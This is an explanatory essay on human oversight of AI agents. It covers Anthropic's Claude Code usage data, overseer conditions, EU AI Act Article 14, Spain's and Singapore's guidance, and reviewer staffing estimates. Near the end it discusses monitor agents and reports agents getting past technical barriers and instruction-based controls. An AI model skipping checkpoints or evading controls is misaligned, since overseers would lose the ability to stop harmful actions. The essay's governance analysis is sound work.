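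Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account. The company analysed millions of interactions with its models, including those in Claude Code, its coding agent. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. It argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action.

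This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that people tire of approving things. But the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or what they missed. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in lighter approval requirements, and its own model classified much of the data.

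In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats such figures as upper limits because its model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The company also points out that software is unusually easy to test. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

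### What an overseer needs

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of these policies limited fully automated decisions, while others emphasised human discretion or required oversight to be effective. Green found too little evidence that people could do what the policies required, and wanted institutions to produce such evidence before relying on oversight. He also worried that oversight could lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

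Later experiments mostly support Green's doubts, but not the conclusion that people can never help. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. They also describe a promising arrangement in which the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely.

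Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as someone who meets four conditions. She has causal power, so she can change what the system does or what results from it, which she couldn't do with a disconnected stop button. She has epistemic access, so she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She has self-control, which she may lack if she is exhausted or if her job is too dull to hold a normal person's attention. She also has fitting intentions, so she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. On their account, the first three conditions make her morally responsible, and the fourth makes her effective as well.

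These conditions help explain why oversight failed in different experiments. The recruiters and bankers could choose whomever they liked and knew how the model worked, but had little incentive to correct discrimination. The programmers could reject the agent's code and presumably wanted it to work, but didn't know it was defective, so better incentives might not have helped them much.

An office can't use the definition to judge whether its own overseer is good enough, because the definition requires "sufficient" knowledge and how much is sufficient depends on the context. The official who raised the number of errors from 200 to 570 had the power to intervene, good intentions and enough knowledge to catch most mistakes. Her knowledge may have been insufficient, but the office would learn this only by counting her errors.

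The EDPS uses the same four conditions and lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, each with a case or a study.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot failed to recognise signs of heart attacks |
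| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI system gave wrong suggestions |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed an algorithm's rating of suspects |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Advisers to the English exams regulator couldn't alter its grading algorithm in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |
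| Overseers have the means to override the system | Polish job centre staff had heavy workloads, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations made wrong advice on antidepressants more harmful |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM's cancer treatment software |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in interpreting a violence risk score |
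| Overseers are able to do the task | The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was watching television on her phone |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Australian officials processed automated debt notices without proper review |

These cases illustrate how oversight can fail, but the EDPS doesn't estimate how often it does. Some are also only loosely related to the assumptions they are paired with. For example, the regulator's advisers in 2020 never had the role of reviewing individual grades, so their lack of power is weak evidence about people who do.

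The second assumption matters for agents. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. These questions help, but an agent can ask only about difficulties it detects. An agent that misreads the carer's hospital address as an ordinary change of address has no reason to stop and ask.

### The same failures in cockpits and control rooms

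Most of these failures happen without AI. The EDPS deliberately covers automated decisions of every kind, and the Australian debt scheme known as Robodebt used no machine learning. It compared income figures from the tax office with the amounts people had reported to the benefits agency. Staff were supposed to review the resulting debt notices, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued more than their accuracy.

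The EDPS attributes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 partly to pilots who depended on automated systems they didn't understand well enough, and who couldn't fly the aircraft effectively when those systems failed. Bainbridge had predicted a similar problem for plant operators.

Some remedies are also older than current AI. Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screener whether she caught them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in AI agents' output in a similar way, and rotating people between tasks so that they don't tire. The welfare office could use planted errors to estimate what share of wrong suspensions its official catches. It would also have to check a sample of the decisions she overturns, or it could end up rewarding her for rejecting everything.

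Other parts of the evidence have no close match in a control room. A recruiter who prefers applicants of her own nationality has a prejudice that a plant operator is unlikely to have about a valve. But that difference comes from judging people, and it would remain if the recruiter used a paper scoring sheet. Silent defects are a better candidate for a concern specific to AI, because an agent can produce polished work that is wrong with no visible sign of the error. However, a mistaken rule in the benefits program also produces plausible payments.

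An overseer may also share the system's mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated when both rely on the same literature and data. In that case, a person's agreement with the system confirms less than it seems to.

A direct test would compare how many errors the same officials caught in advice from a trained model and from a rule-based program that made the same number of errors. None of the experiments above did this. The closest evidence is that Vaccaro and colleagues found similar results in 2024 and 2026, which suggests that the move to generative AI didn't change the basic pattern. This doesn't show whether people would oversee a system without AI any better. On present evidence, the weaknesses look mostly like those of people supervising any machine, though AI seems to make some errors harder to see.

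### Which reasons survive if accuracy doesn't improve?

If a reviewer doesn't reduce errors, the safety argument for having her check every decision is much weaker. It can still hold where she prevents the worst errors but adds milder ones. There can also be a safety argument for having someone supervise the system as a whole. A supervisor who notices that the AI agent has suspended everyone in one hospital, and shuts it down, may prevent more harm than someone who reviews suspensions one at a time. Experiments on individual decisions don't measure this benefit.

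The argument from personal autonomy depends mostly on whether oversight makes decisions more accurate, because an official protects the carer's agency only by correcting mistakes about her. If he adds as many mistakes as he removes, claimants as a group gain nothing.

Oversight meant to build public trust does harm if it performs poorly, because people then trust the system more than they should. Legitimacy is harder to dismiss as a reason for oversight, because a public body may owe citizens someone who can answer for its decisions, even if that person makes mistakes. But the public body should also publish how well its oversight performs. The EDPS recommends a version of this based on Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Under his principles, organisations would have to justify using a system, limit or rotate the terms of those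 who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, disclose test results on oversight, and answer to the courts.

People can be responsible for decisions they get wrong, but only if they have enough power, knowledge and self-control. Many of the overseers in these studies didn't have enough of at least one of these. That makes them poor candidates for blame, although blaming them may be convenient, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

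This evidence weakens the argument from dignity less than the other arguments for human oversight, because a claimant can be owed a hearing even if the person who hears her is no more accurate than the AI agent. In the same way, a defendant is owed a trial even if a statistical model could predict the verdict.

A hearing may also be safer than reviewing every decision. If claimants can ask for one when they think a suspension is wrong, the official mostly sees disputed cases. These probably contain a higher share of errors than the agent's decisions as a whole, and review helps when errors are more common. But this depends on claimants asking for a hearing, and those who are ill, frightened or unable to understand the letter may never do so.

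## How much oversight rules require as autonomy rises

Checking an AI agent's actions takes some of the work the agent was meant to save, but an unattended agent can do more damage before anyone notices. The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight for certain uses of AI but does not specify how much. Spain's supervisory agency usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, while Singapore's guidance on AI agents recommends approval only at significant points.

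### What checking costs

Suppose the welfare office's AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as looking up an address, comparing two income figures or drafting a letter, and 300 of them are suspensions of payments. An official takes two minutes to review an action and works eight hours (480 minutes) without a break. Rounding up, the office needs

reviewers = actions reviewed per day × minutes per review ÷ 480

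Reviewing every action would take 20,000 minutes a day, so the office would need 42 reviewers. Reviewing only the suspensions would take 600 minutes a day, which two reviewers could manage.

The two minutes per review matter as much as the choice of which actions to review. If a proper review takes twenty minutes because it includes reading the claimant's letters, 300 suspensions need 13 reviewers. An office that budgets for only two in effect limits how carefully they can read.

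### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) mentions critical uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The fraud model is probably high-risk, although it only produces scores. Software that routes parcels around a depot overnight with nobody present probably isn't. So a system's autonomy can affect how much oversight the Act requires, but it doesn't determine whether Article 14 applies.

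Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act provides no scale for this and doesn't rank the three factors. More autonomy doesn't always mean more risk. An agent that reschedules office meetings has a lot of autonomy but can do less harm than a fraud-detection model that has little. The Act also doesn't define levels of autonomy, and existing scales would rank some systems differently. A supplier and a regulator could both read the article carefully and still disagree widely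 about how many reviewers a system needs.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
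- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

This list doesn't require a person to approve each action or overseers to catch any particular share of errors. The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is much easier to document than to make useful, because an official can be aware of the bias and still follow bad advice.

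The strictest rule in Article 14 is for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such software may have very little autonomy, since it can just suggest who somebody is, so the rule makes more sense as a response to the harm a false match can do to a person.

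Requiring two confirmations should stop more false matches, but it also leads to more correct ones being rejected. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. If their judgements are independent, a false match gets past both 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one reviewer. But the pair also rejects nearly 10% of correct matches (1 − 0.95²), because one refusal is enough. In practice, two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the gain is probably smaller. Lawmakers also allowed an exception where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. It covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

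### Different reasons from those of 2019

The expert group's 2019 guidelines gave personal autonomy as the first reason for oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi point out in *Better together?* (2025) that the Act doesn't explicitly give oversight this purpose. The Act's preamble mentions the guidelines' principle of respect for personal autonomy, but Article 14 refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights.

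The change makes it clearer whom the overseer protects. The expert group's question about end-users favoured the official, but under Article 14 the carer whose payment is wrongly stopped can cite the risk to her own rights, whether or not the official felt free to disagree with the agent.

Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight can also serve fairness in three ways. Overseers may correct bias, which protects people's right not to be discriminated against. They provide someone who can be held legally accountable, since an AI system can't be liable. And they can bring empathy to a decision, as when a teacher extends a deadline after learning that a failing student is looking after siblings at home.

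The argument about discrimination has the firmest legal basis, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU and therefore part of Article 14's stated aim. But overseers may not prevent discrimination, since the recruiters and bankers followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. Appointing an overseer for the sake of accountability could easily create a scapegoat. Corrêa and colleagues call the overseer the last and weakest link in the chain, and object that Article 14 doesn't explicitly mention organisational measures. The provider makes most of the decisions about oversight but may know little about where the system will be used, and the Act doesn't oblige the provider and deployer to cooperate on oversight before the system is first used.

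Empathy needs time, but an official who spends two minutes on each file reviews 240 suspensions a day and has no time to talk to anyone. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for having no provisions on the duration of oversight. An official who is moved by one claimant's story may be tired when she reads the next, and so may treat similar people differently, which is unfair. Corrêa and colleagues recognise that fairness and empathy are distinct, but don't explain how an overseer should choose when they conflict.

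### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Regulators can't enforce Article 14 yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

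Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending regulation's preamble attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

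The standards matter because Article 14 leaves so much open. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It was still under development in December 2025, according to Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

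Whoever writes such a standard has to decide what would count as proof. Langer and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is easy to do, but an office could tick every box and still miss most wrongful suspensions. At the other, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record which errors they detect and correct. This would measure whether oversight is effective, as the Act intends, but it requires expertise that small businesses lack, and the results may not carry over to another office or to the next version of the software. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant,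 because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could.

The Omnibus moved a related duty, on staff understanding of AI, slightly towards documentation. Organisations must still support that understanding but, according to Mondaq, no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Deployers of high-risk systems still have a stricter duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

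### Spain's preference for approving each action

AESIA's guide to Article 14 isn't binding, but it gives providers and deployers an idea of what a supervisor might expect. AESIA says a human in command should always have ultimate responsibility. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It doesn't particularly recommend a human on the loop, which it defines as someone who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

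In one of the guide's two examples, a system proposes amounts of aid for families, and an official reviews and validates each one. This is sensible when, as in the example, the decisions aren't urgent. In the other, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose proposed by an insulin pump. That works if the dose changes every few days. If the pump responded to blood sugar every few minutes, waiting for a doctor to validate each dose would remove much of the benefit for the patient.

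The guide also repeats two of the expert group's points nearly word for word. The first is that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and the second is that systems with less oversight need more testing. AESIA doesn't reconcile this with its own recommendation. Perhaps it regards high-risk systems as the exception, but Article 14 is about those systems.

In its guide, AESIA also returns to personal autonomy. It repeats the 2019 reason for oversight and describes the power to override or stop a system as the overseer's "autonomy". It also tells deployers to choose a "level of autonomy" for the system. A reader could conclude that Article 14 requires an organisation to balance the system's autonomy against the overseer's, although the article's stated purpose is to protect people from harm.

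The most practical suggestion in the guide is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in real use might cause harm. This precaution is reasonable, but officials who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

### Singapore's checkpoints

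In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which offers voluntary guidance to organisations that deploy agents. The framework describes continuous human oversight of everything agents do as "impractical at scale". IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. An office could restrict autonomy by making the agent follow a fixed procedure, or restrict the action-space by letting it read the tax register but not change it. IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding software enforces to instructions for the agent. An agent with no access to the payment system can't use it, even if it fails to follow an instruction not to.

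Within those limits, a person approves actions at significant checkpoints. IMDA's examples include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints.

In the staffing example, the number of reviewers depends heavily on this list. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible. If the agent also sends 2,000 letters a day and each needs approval, the office has 2,300 actions to review and needs ten people instead of two. The office could reduce the number of checkpoints by restricting the agent's action-space to filling in a few approved templates. But a templated letter can still reveal an illness if it goes to the wrong address, so some may need review anyway.

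IMDA warns that automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, links this bias to a system's record of reliability, so people are likely to check an agent less closely as it improves. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, train reviewers in how agents commonly fail, and track how often reviewers reject actions and how quickly they respond. For high-risk actions, it suggests asking for a written justification whether the reviewer approves or rejects, which would remove the temptation to approve because it takes less effort.

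A low rejection rate in the tracking figures, like the Spanish police's frequent agreement with VioGén, doesn't prove automation bias. If 2% of the agent's suspensions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject only 2% of them. To interpret the rate, the office would need an independent estimate of the agent's errors, perhaps from a second, slower review of a random sample.

One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%,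 which include security changes. The case study reports cost savings but no error rates, so it is better evidence that companies can run such a scheme than that it is safe.

The usual approach, as in Article 14, is to take a system's autonomy as given and require oversight to match it. Dayos instead asked how much review its staff could realistically provide and limited the agent's autonomy accordingly. This is probably the more useful starting point for an office with two reviewers.

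### Other ways to divide the work

An office can change an agent's level of autonomy over time. In 2021, Methnani and colleagues proposed "variable autonomy", in which people or the system can adjust the level during use. They argued that a person's presence alone isn't meaningful control. The welfare office might let the agent suspend payments in simple cases but require confirmation for a month after the tax register changes its format. This puts people's attention where errors are likely, if somebody recognises when to change the level. But the official then takes over just when the work has become unusual and she is out of practice, a problem that Bainbridge described. The agent should not be able to raise its own level, though it could reasonably lower it by asking for help.

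AI can also help with the oversight. Corrêa and colleagues say that oversight by other technology is preferable where there is far more information than people can handle, as in monitoring an electricity network. IMDA recommends automatic alerts and agents that monitor other agents. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of the welfare agent's 10,000 actions. Even if none of those 100 actions are suspensions, the office has 400 actions to review in total, which two people can still manage. But the monitor may miss the same things as the agent, especially if both use the same model. IMDA also warns against taking an agent's written reasoning at face value. Officials would still have to inspect some of the actions the monitor didn't flag to learn what it misses.

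Another answer is to require justification before anyone switches the system on. Green proposed that public agencies show that using an algorithm is appropriate, as well as providing the evidence on oversight, and submit the whole case for democratic review. Some companies have internal versions of this process. The drug company MSD told IMDA that it sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the highest levels get a further technical review where appropriate. MSD is also adding software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. Requiring justification in advance can stop a bad purchase, which someone reviewing individual suspensions can't do. But the system and the claims it receives can change in unexpected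 ways after approval, so it still needs some monitoring.

Finally, rule-makers can forbid a system. Mitchell and colleagues would do this for fully autonomous agents, and Dayos does it for one tenth of its requests. The AI Act also prohibits some practices, including social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work, but these prohibitions concern how people use AI, not how independently it acts.

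| Answer | What takes up people's time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Every action | Becomes slow or careless as volume rises |
| Approve weighty or irreversible actions | Actions on the list | Misses harm that builds up from minor steps |
| Adjust autonomy during use | Deciding when to change the level, and taking over | People take over when the work is hardest |
| Use AI to help oversee | Alerts, and samples of what raised no alert | The monitor may share the agent's blind spots |
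| Justify the use beforehand | Assessment and public review | Conditions change after approval |
| Forbid the system | Doing the work by other means | Gives up the benefits, and people make mistakes too |

These answers work better together. The welfare office could justify the agent publicly, bar it from disability claims, have officials confirm suspensions in all other claims, and check the remaining steps with a monitor and random samples. Two reviewers might be enough if the files are simple, but they might not keep up if each review takes twenty minutes, so the office should probably check before it promises anything.

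### Is oversight incompatible with agents?

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory and guidance documents and identified a "human oversight paradox", in which requirements for human control conflict with the autonomy of AI systems.

Requiring a person to approve every step would conflict with system autonomy by definition, but Article 14 doesn't require this, and Singapore's framework advises against relying on it. An agent can choose which records to check, in what order, and how to interpret them, but still need approval before stopping anyone's payments. It loses some autonomy at that point, and the office still saves most of the labour.

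Delay does little harm in this example. IMDA recommends denying agents permission by default when no supervisor is available, so a suspension proposed at two in the morning would wait until nine. The office might pay a few people slightly longer than it should, but no claimant would lose her rent money overnight because of a misread address.

The claim that autonomy is incompatible with human oversight is stronger where waiting does harm. Software that defends a hospital's network against an attack may have only seconds to isolate a computer, which is too little time for a person to approve it. People can still set limits in advance, test the software, shut it down and review its actions the next day. But they have given up control over the action itself, and a rule that required effective intervention at that moment would in practice forbid the software.

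Checkpoints also fail when the problem lies in earlier actions that each look minor. An agent might send a claimant three confusing letters, record each unanswered one as a refusal to cooperate, and then propose a suspension that seems well supported by the file. The official would review the suspension in time to stop it, but would approve it because of misleading evidence. Adding reviewers wouldn't help much unless they could see how the agent had produced that evidence.

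An agent that works around its restrictions is harder to oversee, because a checkpoint protects nobody if the agent can skip it. IMDA advises enforcing approvals through system controls rather than instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since OpenAI's agents also got past technical barriers. With such agents, the office would have to know that its controls work before relying on an official's right to refuse.
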